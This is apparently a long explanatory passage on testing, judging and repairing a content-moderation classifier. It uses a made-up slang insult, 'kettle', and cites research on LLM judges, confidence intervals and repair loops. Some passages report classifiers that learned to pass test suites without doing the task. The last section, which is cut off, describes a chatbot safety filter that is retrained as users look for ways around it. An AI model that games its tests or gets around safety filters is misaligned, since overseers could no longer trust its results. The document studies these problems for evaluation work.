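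Some of this work can be automated. The AEON program scores each altered sentence for similarity to the original, giving extra weight to the words around the change. It also measures naturalness by hiding one word at a time and having a language model estimate that word's probability. Filtering by these scores reduced false alarms from 44% to 26%. The naturalness score could do harm with new slang, though. A language model trained before the insult came into use would give "kettle" a very low probability after "My neighbour is a", so the program might discard the very posts that the website needs.

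### Measuring agreement

The share of posts on which two reviewers agree can be misleading. *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* (2026), in which a language model sorted software problem reports, gives an example. Someone who never used the label of interest would still have agreed with the model on 90% of the reports, because the label was rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

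Chance agreement is how often the reviewers would agree if each assigned labels at random but at their usual rates. If two reviewers agree on 90% of posts and each calls half of them abusive, chance agreement is 50% and κ is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. If one reviewer calls a tenth of the posts abusive and the other calls none abusive, they also agree on 90%, but chance agreement is 90% too and κ is 0. κ can also be low when nearly every post is abusive, even if the reviewers rarely disagree, which is one reason to mix in harmless posts.

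A high κ shows that the reviewers agree with each other, but they may all be wrong. Three people who have never heard the insult will agree that "My neighbour is a kettle" is harmless nonsense. At least two of the three reviewers should therefore know the usage, and some should be older users, who are its targets. If the older users call a post abusive and everyone else calls it harmless, the testers should reread the post and ask why the reviewers disagree before voting. The disagreement may reveal a second meaning or a gap in the house rules.

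### Why passed tests need checking too

The suite from earlier contains no older abuse, so the filter would fail nearly all of its insults. To estimate how much real abuse gets through, the website needs posts that contain other abuse about as often as real ones do. Suppose it generates 240 such posts and the filter misses 150 of them, or 62.5%. The reviewers then remove 40:

| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Of these, counted as failures |
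|---|---|---|
| "Kettle" is not an insult here | 14 | 14 |
| Reviewers could not tell | 9 | 8 |
| No user would write this | 5 | 3 |
| Near-duplicate | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 40 | 30 |

That leaves 120 failures in 200 valid cases, a failure rate of 60%. If the testers had checked only the failures, they would have removed 30 invalid posts but kept the ten that the filter passed, and the rate would have been 120/210, or 57%. Checking only the failures makes the filter look better than it is, but it is tempting because there are fewer of them and the filter's developers will want to dispute them.

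### Letting a language model judge

A team with 20,000 generated posts may want a language model to check the labels. This model, usually called a judge, also has a knowledge cutoff date, so it may make the same mistakes as the classifier.

In *RealFactBench*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked seven language models whether claims were true or false, and allowed "unknown" as an answer. GPT-4o had an F1 of 70.1 out of 100 on claims from before 2024 and 48.7 on claims from 2025, and its "unknown" answers rose from 7.5% to 29%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the seven, fell from 72.9 to 64.4. The paper presents this as a comparison before and after each model's cutoff, but it used the same dates for all seven. The newer claims may also have been harder for other reasons, so missing knowledge may explain only part of the drop.

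Web search raised GPT-4o's F1 on the whole collection from 64.5 to 83.8. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers retested only the claims the model had got wrong, so searching could never turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

The website could instead tell the judge what the new insult means. Whether a judge uses this information depends on the model. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct answers in an answer key with wrong ones and instructed judges to grade by the key. On science questions with random replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, because it often relied on its own knowledge instead of the key. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges also followed the key more closely on facts that change quickly, which is encouraging for slang.

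Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, tested seven models on true claims about events after their cutoffs, using only claims that the models had first misjudged. Given correct evidence, the models still misjudged between 3% and 75% of them. Llama3-8B, a small model, did best, but it was also the most easily misled by false evidence in another part of the study. Since every claim was true, a model that accepted any evidence it was given would have scored perfectly.

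In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested whether LLM judges detect outdated documents. Each faulty answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. The judge received the titles, dates and summaries of both standards. In some runs it also received a line from a record of replacements. The researchers had deleted half the entries in this record, so it listed some replaced standards as still in force. The table shows how many of 24 such faults each judge detected.

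| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it was incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the record than without it. The judges passed most of the missed faults without comment. The warning helped three of the four, but false alarms also returned. GPT-5.5, for example, wrongly reported 8 of 48 standards as replaced when a newer document had only amended them. With a complete record, all four judges caught at least 47 of 48 faults, but a simple lookup would have done so too.

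Lee and colleagues found judges that ignored what they were given, and Shah and colleagues found some that relied on it too much. Neither team studied abuse, but both results suggest how the website should write its prompt. The prompt should include the definition of the insult with dated examples. If it also lists known insults, it should state that the list is incomplete, since a judge might otherwise treat any word not on it as harmless. The website then has to test the judge on posts that knowledgeable people have labelled.

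### Correcting a judge's count

Those labelled posts also make it possible to correct the judge's count. Let q₁ be the share of true insults that the judge recognises and q₀ the share of harmless posts that it recognises as harmless. If the judge calls a share p of all posts insults, the true share θ is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating q₁ and q₀ from examples that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge labels 46% of the posts containing "kettle" as insults. On the posts with human labels, it correctly labelled 60% of the insults (q₁) and 95% of the harmless uses (q₀). The corrected share is (0.46 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.41/0.55, or about 75%, so the raw count would have missed more than a third of the insults.

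Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because the denominator is then small. Dividing by 0.1, for example, turns an error of one point into an error of ten. Reusing q₁ and q₀ in a new setting is also risky. In one of Fiedler's comparisons of two language models, using the same values for both gave a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

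The correction can't repair a comparison in which the judge and the filter make the same mistakes. If both label a post with the new insult as harmless, the program counts the filter's answer as correct. Adding a second judge from the same period may not help, because agreement between models is evidence of reliability, not accuracy, as *Well-Typed ComfyUI Cannot Go Wrong* also points out. It is safer to use a judge to remove gibberish and near-duplicates and have people decide about the insult itself.

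### How precise is 60%?

Another 200 posts of the same kind would give a slightly different failure rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the long-run rate. For an observed rate p̂ in n cases, it is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 120 failures in 200 cases, this gives about 53% to 67%.

The simpler textbook interval, p̂ ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is almost the same here but is unreliable near 0% and 100%. With no failures in 20 cases, it runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the filter never fails, while the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 16%. In simulations, Anglin (2026), *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, found that with high success rates and fewer than 50 cases, the simple 95% interval often contained the true value less than 90% of the time, and occasionally 60% or less.

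Anglin calculates that estimating the accuracy of a classifier that is right 90% of the time takes about 145 cases for an interval of ±5 points and about 560 for ±2.5. Each functional test needs that many cases, so a suite with 1,000 cases spread over 50 behaviours gives only a rough estimate of accuracy on any one of them.

### Cases from the same template

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. If the filter misses "My neighbour is a kettle", it will almost certainly miss "My dentist is a kettle" too, so the second case adds very little information. Anglin discusses the same problem for several texts by one person and uses the design effect, a standard correction from survey research:

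design effect = 1 + ρ × (B − 1)

For templates, B is the number of cases per template, and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are. ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than any other results, and 1 if the filter always gets all of a template's cases right or all of them wrong. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

If the 200 cases had come from ten templates with 20 cases each, and ρ was 0.3, the design effect would be 1 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.7, so the 200 cases would be worth about 30 independent ones. The interval around 60% would widen to 42–75%. With so few templates, Anglin's further correction would widen it to 40–77%. If ρ was 1, the 200 cases would be worth only ten independent ones.

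Corrections of this size occur in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports margins of error more than three times as large when related questions are treated as a group. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), accounting for shared prompts widened the intervals for individual models by a median factor of 4.1. Posts that a language model wrote in response to the same prompt are also related, even if no two share a sentence. The website should record which prompt produced each post and treat 53% to 67% as the narrowest interval it can justify.

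### Failures found by searching

A search such as AdaTest's looks for failures on purpose, so its results don't give a failure rate. Testers can only recover a rate if they know how likely the search was to select each input. Suppose software ranks 10,000 real posts by how risky they look. The testers label 100 of the riskiest 1,000 and 100 of the other 9,000, and find 50 errors in the first group and 2 in the second. The raw rate is 52/200, or 26%. Weighting each group by its actual size gives

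0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%

*Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) presents DeepEST, a more elaborate version of this idea. DeepEST selects more of the examples that the classifier is likely to get wrong, then adjusts the accuracy estimate for this uneven selection, so the same labelled examples can be used to find failures and measure accuracy. AdaTest doesn't make this adjustment because nobody knows the probability that a language model would propose a particular sentence.

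### Many tests at once

The more tests the website runs, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. Suppose it runs 30 functional tests with 20 independent cases each, and the filter's true failure rate is 10% on all of them. There is about a 73% chance that at least one test shows a failure rate of 25% or more. If the testers report only the worst result, they will wrongly suggest that the filter is weaker on that test than on the others.

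When testers want to say which differences are statistically significant, they can use Holm's method. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work.)

Shah and colleagues made twelve comparisons between ways of presenting the incomplete record. With the warning, Claude caught eight more faults and lost none. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, the probability of all eight going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 0.008. Four other comparisons had smaller p-values, so Holm's method multiplies this one by eight, giving 0.062, just above the usual limit of 0.05. The warning may still have had an effect on Claude, but 24 faults were too few to establish it among so many comparisons.

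For the website, the simplest protection is to write new cases for any test that looks bad and run it again, because a real weakness will show up a second time.

### What zero failures show

Suppose the filter passes all 300 cases of a test. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of this happening is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound of 1%:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

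If none of n cases fails, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *R-BED* (2026) gives the number of cases without a failure needed to rule out higher failure rates with 95% confidence: 29 for a rate of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The cases must be independent and come from the same distribution as real inputs, so 300 cases made by putting different names into one template don't qualify.

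A test that finds no failures is good evidence against common failures but weak evidence against rare ones. Kaur (2026) calculates the difference in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. After 520 cases without a failure, the odds of a 0.5% failure rate relative to a 1% rate are about 14 times higher than before. The odds of a 0.05% rate relative to a 0.1% rate are only 1.3 times higher, because neither rate would produce many failures in 520 cases.

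The result is also too optimistic if the testers adjust the filter until it passes. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) makes this point about choosing a classifier's decision threshold after seeing the results. If the website's testers lower the score at which the filter flags a post until all 300 cases pass, they need 300 new cases to support the 1% bound.

### From the test to the website

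To find out how much the new insult matters overall, the website multiplies the failure rate by the share of traffic affected:

0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012

The insult accounts for 1.2 percentage points of error, or 12,000 mistakes per million posts. The interval for the failure rate gives a range of about 10,600 to 13,300 mistakes. This calculation holds only if the generated posts resemble the real ones in every way that affects the filter.

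The presence of older abuse is one such feature. Suppose 120 of the 200 valid cases contain no older abuse and the filter misses 114 of them, while it misses only 6 of the other 80. If 80% of real posts with the insult contain no older abuse, instead of the 60% in the test, the failure rate in use would be

0.8 × 114/120 + 0.2 × 6/80 = 0.775

or 15,500 mistakes per million posts. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting when existing tests don't match actual use. It can only correct for features that the testers have thought of and whose frequency they know.

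A fresh random sample of real posts doesn't depend on the generator. Among 2,000 posts, about 40 would contain the insult, and the filter would misjudge about 24 of them, along with about 98 of the other 1,960. Someone reading all 122 errors without knowing what to look for could easily miss the pattern. With 24 errors in 40 posts, the interval for the error rate is also much wider, from 45% to 74%. The website would have to label about 10,000 random posts to get 200 with the insult.

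The 2% is also uncertain. If it comes from finding 40 such posts in a sample of 2,000, the true share could be from 1.5% to 2.7%, and this range affects the final figure more than the uncertainty about the failure rate does. The website can improve the estimate with little work by having software count every post that contains "kettle" and asking moderators to read a few hundred of them to see how many are insults. Running the filter on those insults also checks the generated test directly. If the filter misses far more or far fewer than 60% of them, the website should use the rate from the real posts and find out how the generated ones differ.

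## Finding the cause, repairing the classifier and testing again

Suppose the count on real posts confirms that the filter misses about 60% of the comments that use "kettle" as an insult. The failed tests don't identify the cause. The most obvious one is the age of the training data, since all 20,000 posts date from 2019, but the same failures could come from the filter's design, chance during training, the threshold score for flagging a post, or a house rule that people interpret differently. If the real fault is a badly chosen threshold, the website could spend money on thousands of new labels without fixing it.

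### Comparisons that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts a particular result in a comparison that the website can run:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear rule | Several moderators label the failed posts independently | They often disagree |
| Threshold | Read the abuse scores of insults and harmless uses | Insults score clearly higher, but below 0.50 |
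| Chance in training | Retrain on the same data with other random seeds | Some of the new filters pass |
| Old data | Retrain on equally many newer posts from the same forum | The failure rate drops |
| Unsuitable source | Retrain on equally many posts of the same age from elsewhere | The failure rate drops |
| Particular training examples | Remove them, retrain, and compare with removing as many at random | It drops only when the suspects are gone |
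| Design of the filter | Fine-tune on a small number of failing cases | It hardly changes |

The top two comparisons should come first because they need no retraining. If moderators can't agree whether a post breaks the rules, no training data will make the filter reliable on such posts, and the website has to clarify the rule.

Comparing scores shows whether changing the threshold could help. Suppose the filter gives "My neighbour is a kettle" a score of 0.44 and "My neighbour has a kettle" a score of 0.08. A threshold of 0.30 would separate them, but the website would have to check how many other harmless posts the filter would then flag. If both sentences score 0.03, no threshold can separate them.

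*Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a related repair, temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw scores by one positive number fitted on held-out data. This makes an overconfident classifier's probabilities more realistic. For a two-way filter, it doesn't change the ranking of the posts or move any post across the 0.50 threshold, because dividing by a positive number preserves the order and sign of the raw scores. Scaling can therefore improve decisions about which posts need a moderator, but the filter will still miss the same insults at that threshold.

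The two comparisons for age and source copy the design Justen and colleagues used for newspaper comments. If the filter trained on 2026 posts does better, something in the newer posts helps, though not necessarily the posts with "kettle". The website can check by replacing the "kettle" posts with other 2026 posts and training again. If the failures return, the missing usage caused them.

### Chance in training

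Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the examples. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so developers can repeat a run or change only the seed.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers on the same photographs, each with a different seed. They tested each classifier on ordinary held-out photographs, distorted copies, and ObjectNet, a collection of images of familiar objects in varied settings.

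| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

The 50 models performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, but two picked at random would typically differ by two or three points on pixelated ones. Held-out accuracy did not reliably indicate which models would do well on the distorted images.

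The same thing happened with medical classifiers. Ten models for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning, yet their AUC varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Among ten classifiers of skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance in the test sample would easily explain, though D'Amour and colleagues treat this result as exploratory.

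They distinguish such cases from a structural conflict between the training data and the task. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they suspect are cancerous, so a classifier scores better on held-out data if it uses the ink. Every well-trained model should then learn the same shortcut, whatever its random seed. If only some seeds produce the failure, the training data allowed several rules with equal held-out scores, and the seed determined which one each model learned.

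If ten versions of the website's filter, trained with different seeds, all miss the insult, chance is an unlikely cause, which leaves the data or the design. If four of the ten catch it, chance played a part, but so did the data, which contained too little to determine which of the two rules a filter would learn. Adding examples that separate the rules would still help.

The effect of the random seed varies between models. *Cracks in Embeddings* (2026) fine-tuned four chest X-ray models with three additional seeds. Two barely changed, with a standard deviation in AUC of at most 0.001, while a third, CheXWorld, averaged 0.579 after scoring 0.616 with the original seed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds per task and found a variance of 18.2 on one task, or a standard deviation of about 4.3 points of accuracy.

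Differences of that size can easily be mistaken for an effect of new data. Suppose failure rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the website trains five filters on old posts and five on new ones. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of

4 × √(1/5 + 1/5) = 2.5 points

so a gap of less than about 5 points could be chance. With a single filter on each side, the standard error would be 5.7 points.

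If the website trains ten filters and keeps the one that passes, that filter may only have been lucky on this particular test. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Jordan that seeds which did better on one test set did no better on average on another. The paper's own experiments instead measured whether a model's answer provably stays the same under small changes to the input. On that measure, the correlation between test sets was 0.96 in one case and 0.46 in another. A seed's advantage can therefore carry over to other tests, but the website would need new test cases to find out whether it does.

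### Inoculation

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) proposed a quick way to tell a gap in the training data from a weakness in the model. Testers split the difficult cases into two parts, briefly train the model further on a few cases from one part, and then test it on the other part and on the original test set.

Liu and colleagues tried this on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Other researchers had built difficult versions of the test by altering the sentences:

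| Difficulty | Result on the difficult cases | Result on the original test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase such as "and false is not true" | Nearly all lost accuracy returns | Stays high | The training data lacked such sentences |
| Spelling mistakes, or the phrase "and true is true" five times over | Little improvement | Stays the same | The model can't easily learn to handle them |
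| Sentences with numbers | All lost accuracy returns | Drops substantially | The difficult cases follow a pattern that conflicts with the original data |

One of the models needed only 100 examples, equivalent to less than 0.03% of its original training data, to recover more than 90% of the accuracy it lost to the irrelevant phrases. Spelling mistakes remained hard even for a version of the model that read words letter by letter.

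The model probably didn't learn arithmetic from 100 examples, although the result for numbers looks like a success. About 35% of the test cases contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three simple rules were enough for an accuracy above 80%. The model could learn such rules quickly, but they were wrong for ordinary sentences.

In the kettle example, the website could fine-tune its filter on 50 insults and 50 harmless uses, then test it on other posts of both kinds. Equal numbers matter because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a model that sees mostly one label during fine-tuning may just learn to give that label. If the filter then handles both senses and is as good as before on everything else, missing examples are the most likely cause. The website would still need the comparison of periods and sources to find out why they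 were missing. If nothing improves with 100 posts, it should try several hundred before concluding that the filter's design is at fault, since the result can depend on the number of examples.

### Removing suspect examples

Sometimes the suspected cause of an error is the examples in the training data. The website's audit found that staff had collected half the posts by searching for known insults, so nearly every training post with "idiot" may be abusive. This could be why the filter flags people who merely quote the word.

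In principle, one could remove each training example in turn, retrain, and see what changes. With 20,000 posts, this would take 20,000 training runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) discusses a common substitute, influence functions, which estimate from a single trained model how its predictions would change if one example counted slightly more in training. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses a related method to examine a classifier that labelled a picture of a sheep as a dog. Of the two most influential training images, one showed a dalmatian and the other showed both a dog and a sheep.

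Rankings like this are suggestions, because the estimates can be wrong. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) examines methods that follow the course of training and finds errors when their formulas don't match details of the actual training procedure, such as the learning rate. Hardware rounding adds errors that a better formula can't remove.

Retraining a model without the suspect examples tests whether they caused the error. *DATE-LM* (2025) planted false facts in a language model's training data, such as that the Italian cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. It then removed the ten top-ranked examples for each fact and retrained the model. The model repeated the false facts less often when an attribution method had chosen the examples than when simpler methods had.

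A change in one prediction proves very little, however, because a deliberate search for training examples that reverse it is likely to succeed. In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) could always reverse a simple binary classifier's prediction by relabelling fewer than 2% of the training examples. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) presents an algorithm that looks for the smallest set of training examples whose removal reverses a prediction.

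The website should therefore choose which training posts it suspects before looking at the effect of removing them, and measure a failure rate over many posts. It could remove 500 abusive posts with "idiot" from the keyword half, and in a second run remove 500 other abusive posts at random instead. If false alarms on quoted insults drop from 40% to 15% in the first run and stay at 39% in the second, the keyword posts caused much of the problem. Adding harmless posts that quote "idiot" is a better repair than removing the abusive ones, because a filter trained on the smaller set might miss real insults.

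### New data, new labels or less old data

The repair should match the cause. A filter whose training data lacks a new usage needs recent examples of it, and one trained on posts from the wrong source needs posts from the right one. If the posts are suitable but the labels are wrong or a rule has changed, the posts need to be relabeled.

When a classification rule changes, often only some records need new labels. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives the example of a bank that flags payments above 5,000 units and lowers the limit to 3,000. Only payments between the two amounts need a new label. Lamaakal's software compares the old and new rules, finds the stored records the change could affect, relabels the clear cases automatically and sends doubtful ones to people. It then updates the classifier with the relabelled records and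 a sample of unaffected ones.

On tests with financial, demographic, security and network data, the method reprocessed 14.7% of the records, found 94.6% of those that the change affected, and was 92.3% accurate. An update took 179 seconds on average, compared with 993 seconds for relabelling everything and retraining from scratch. These savings depend on rules that a computer can execute, which "no insults" is not, so the website would have to search for candidate posts and ask moderators to read them.

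Software can also look for individual labelling mistakes. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) ranks examples by self-influence, which measures how strongly an example affects the model's error on that same example. Wrongly labelled examples tend to rank high because the rest of the data contradicts their labels. The paper tests this by deliberately mislabelling 10% of the examples. Systematic mistakes are harder to find this way. If annotators marked most harmless tweets in a dialect as offensive, each wrong label would match the labels on similar tweets, and the few correctly labelled tweets might rank high instead.

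Dropping old data is useful when the data contradicts current practice, as it does after the rules change. *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) distinguishes training on a sliding window of recent data from training on the full history. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes a compromise that keeps the old examples but gives newer ones more weight. For "kettle", the website has no reason to drop anything, because its 2019 posts about appliances still have the right label and the repaired filter will need them.

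### Sending uncertain cases to people

Until retraining is finished, the website could let moderators decide the cases in which the filter has low confidence. This works only if the filter also has low confidence in the cases it gets wrong. An outdated filter may give "My neighbour is a kettle" an abuse score of 0.03, which indicates high confidence that the post is harmless, so the post never reaches a moderator.

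*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of a current commercial model, found a related problem. Yadav ran the model on 142,658 online comments, each with a known share of human raters who had called it toxic. The model's confidence was no better than chance at identifying the comments on which raters disagreed most. The model gave one sarcastic comment a 96% probability of being toxic, although only 30% of the raters had called it toxic.

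Yadav also asked the model about six specific aspects, such as threats and insults, and measured how uncertain the answers were. This raised the AUC for identifying disputed comments from 0.46 to 0.75. The extra questions did not help with classifiers built specifically for toxicity, whose confidence already partly reflected disagreement. For the model in the main audit, ordinary confidence still better predicted which automatic decisions were likely to be serious mistakes. A website therefore has to decide whether moderators should see disputed posts or probable errors.

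*When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) compares the software's decisions on a message in plain English and on a version that mixes languages. If the decisions differ, the message goes to a person. Applying this to slang would require a program that restates the slang in ordinary words, and that program would already need the meaning of the new insult.

For a known gap, the simplest temporary measure is to send every comment containing "kettle" to a moderator. If 2,000 of 100,000 comments use the word as an insult, and these make up three quarters of all comments containing it, moderators would have to read about 2,670 comments, which takes a little over seven hours at ten seconds each. Their decisions also give the website correctly labelled examples of both senses of the word, which it can use for the repair.

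### AdaTest's repair loop

Generated examples are the fastest way to fill a known gap. In AdaTest, once the testing loop has found failures, developers fine-tune the classifier on them and then search for failures in the new version. Ribeiro and Lundberg emphasise the second search because a first repair often overcorrects. In one case, a sentiment classifier had labelled neutral statements about immigration as negative. After fine-tuning, it labelled the clearly negative sentence "I oppose the Muslim ban" as neutral. Another round of tests exposed this mistake and supplied the examples to correct it.

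To measure the benefit, they repaired two RoBERTa models, one for recognising duplicate questions and one for sentiment. Each had high failure rates on six topics. They repaired these with either 50 examples per topic from CheckList's templates or the tests from several rounds of AdaTest, which averaged 42 per topic for questions and 56 for sentiment. In both versions, half the fine-tuning data came from the original training set, so that the model could still perform its original task. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

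| Test data | Before repair | Repaired with templates | Repaired with AdaTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions, ordinary | 91.9 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Duplicate questions, harder dataset | 44.4 | 32.9 | 53.8 |
| Sentiment, ordinary | 76.8 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| Sentiment, harder dataset | 62.0 | 63.0 | 67.0 |

On the harder question pairs, the templates made the model much worse and AdaTest made it better. The ordinary scores hardly differed, so anyone who looked only at those would have thought the two repairs equally good. Still, AdaTest's 53.8% on the harder pairs is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

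Template data also tended to break topics that the model had previously passed, probably in part because the templates are so uniform. For example, after training on pairs like "How do I become more patient?" and "How do I become less irritable?", the model also treated "more patient" and "more irritable" as the same question. But uniformity can't be the whole explanation, because data from only the first round of AdaTest was more varied and still tended to break other topics. Data from the later rounds was needed to prevent this.

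In a practical trial, one member of the team with the email classifier spent about three hours repairing it. Its F1 score rose from 51.4 to 77.3 on one new dataset and from 54.4 to 76.5 on another. The team's earlier attempt, which used examples an expert had generated with GPT-3, had reached about 66 on both. The models date from 2022, but the process of searching for failures again after each repair doesn't depend on them.

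### Classifiers that learn the test

A test suite is an obvious source of data for repairing a classifier, since it already contains labelled examples that the classifier gets wrong. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes HateCheck's creators, who thought their models would benefit from more training cases with negated hate, reclaimed slurs and counter speech, but warned that such data might introduce new biases.

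Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, tested what happens. They trained BERT on the same two tweet collections that HateCheck's creators had used for their BERT models, and then fine-tuned it on part of HateCheck. In each experiment they left something out of the fine-tuning and tested the model on it:

- When they left out one target group, accuracy on that group rose. The sentences about other groups came from the same templates, so this was the easiest case.
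- When they left out one behaviour, accuracy on it also rose, but by less.
- When they left out a whole class of related behaviours, such as everything involving negation, accuracy on that class did not improve.

The F1 on real tweets fell significantly, and one example suggests why. A harmless tweet asked for a scholarship and was typed with a space after every letter. The model gave it a 98% probability of being non-hateful before fine-tuning, but only 1% afterwards. HateCheck contains hateful messages with spaces between the letters, and the model had probably learned to treat the spaces themselves as a sign of hate.

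In a larger study, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, used CheckList's suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. Models again improved most on behaviours they had trained on and less on new ones. Ordinary accuracy usually fell. How far it fell depended on whether the training included original data alongside the test cases:

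| Training | Average score on ordinary test data |
|---|---|
| Original data first, then test cases only | 67.5 |
| Original data and test cases together | 76.3 |
| Original data first, then both together | 88.0 |

Some models learned to pass the tests without doing the task. One sentiment model was trained only on invariance and directional tests, most of which it could pass by always giving the same answer. It labelled 95% of real film reviews negative, although only about 47% were. On the suite's sentences with fixed labels, it predicted "negative" for only 0.3%, although 43% were negative. It had apparently learned to give one answer for reviews and another for test sentences.

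Training on large collections of real or generated text can also overcorrect a classifier. Jin and colleagues tested a version of HateBERT with extra training on ToxiGen, a large dataset of implicit hate. They expected it to catch more of the indirect messages in GPT-HateCheck, but it classified most examples as non-hateful, and its macro F1 was much lower than before the extra training.

These results are compatible with AdaTest's success. Ribeiro and Lundberg got their better results by writing new tests against each repaired version, while Luz de Araujo and Roth used fixed test suites, as most teams would. Mixing in original data is not enough by itself, since Ribeiro and Lundberg also did so and their template repairs still did damage.

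### A repair that flags the kettle on the stove

The website's first repair goes wrong in a similar way. The testers generate 400 posts that use "kettle" as an insult, label them all "abusive", mix them with the old posts and retrain the filter. When they rerun the 200 valid cases from the earlier test, failures fall from 120 to 8.

All 200 cases are insults, so a filter that flags every post containing "kettle" would pass them all. To check for this, a tester who has not seen the repair data writes 100 new contrast pairs, such as "Our chairman is a kettle" and "Our chairman bought a kettle". The table shows how three versions of the filter perform on these pairs.

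| Version of the filter | Insults missed | Harmless uses flagged | Pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 95 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Trained on insults only | 6 of 100 | 71 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Trained on insults and harmless uses | 9 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 85 of 100 |

Overall accuracy would not have revealed the problem with the first repair. Of 100,000 comments, about 2,000 contain the insult and 670 use the word harmlessly. The repair reduces the missed insults from 1,200 to at most 120 or so, and adds about 470 false alarms. Total errors therefore fall by roughly 600 and accuracy rises by 0.6 points, even though the filter now blocks most of the people who use the word harmlessly when writing about their kitchen.

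For the second repair, the testers add 400 harmless posts. Some are about appliances, some object to the insult, and some come from older users who call themselves kettles. The filter now misses slightly more insults than it did after the first repair, but it handles most pairs correctly.

The testers then need new cases, because the filter may have learned new shortcuts from the second repair. They could try "Police kettled the marchers for two hours", which refers to a crowd-control tactic, or a post about kettlebells in a gym. They should also try "Our chairman is a plumber". If the filter flags that sentence, it has learned the sentence pattern of the generated insults instead of the word.

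### A safety filter that is updated in production

Companies that run chatbots face this work constantly because people keep looking for ways around their safety filters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes a filter whose makers had automated most of the repair. Several of the researchers work for Sangfor Technologies, which sells the filter and so has an interest in good results.

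A round of updates begins when employees collect examples of a new problem or when software notices unusual conversations. For the second route, the software turns each conversation x into a list of numbers φ(x) that represents its content. It then compares the conversation with its ten closest training examples, x₁ to x₁₀:

novelty(x) = (1/10) × Σ [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))]

The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction, so the novelty score is close to 0 for a conversation that resembles the training data. The software also scores each training example against the others, and keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of those examples. It then groups similar conversations and reports only groups of at least 30. A person decides whether each reported group is a new kind of harm, a harmless change or noise.

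The remaining steps run mostly without people:

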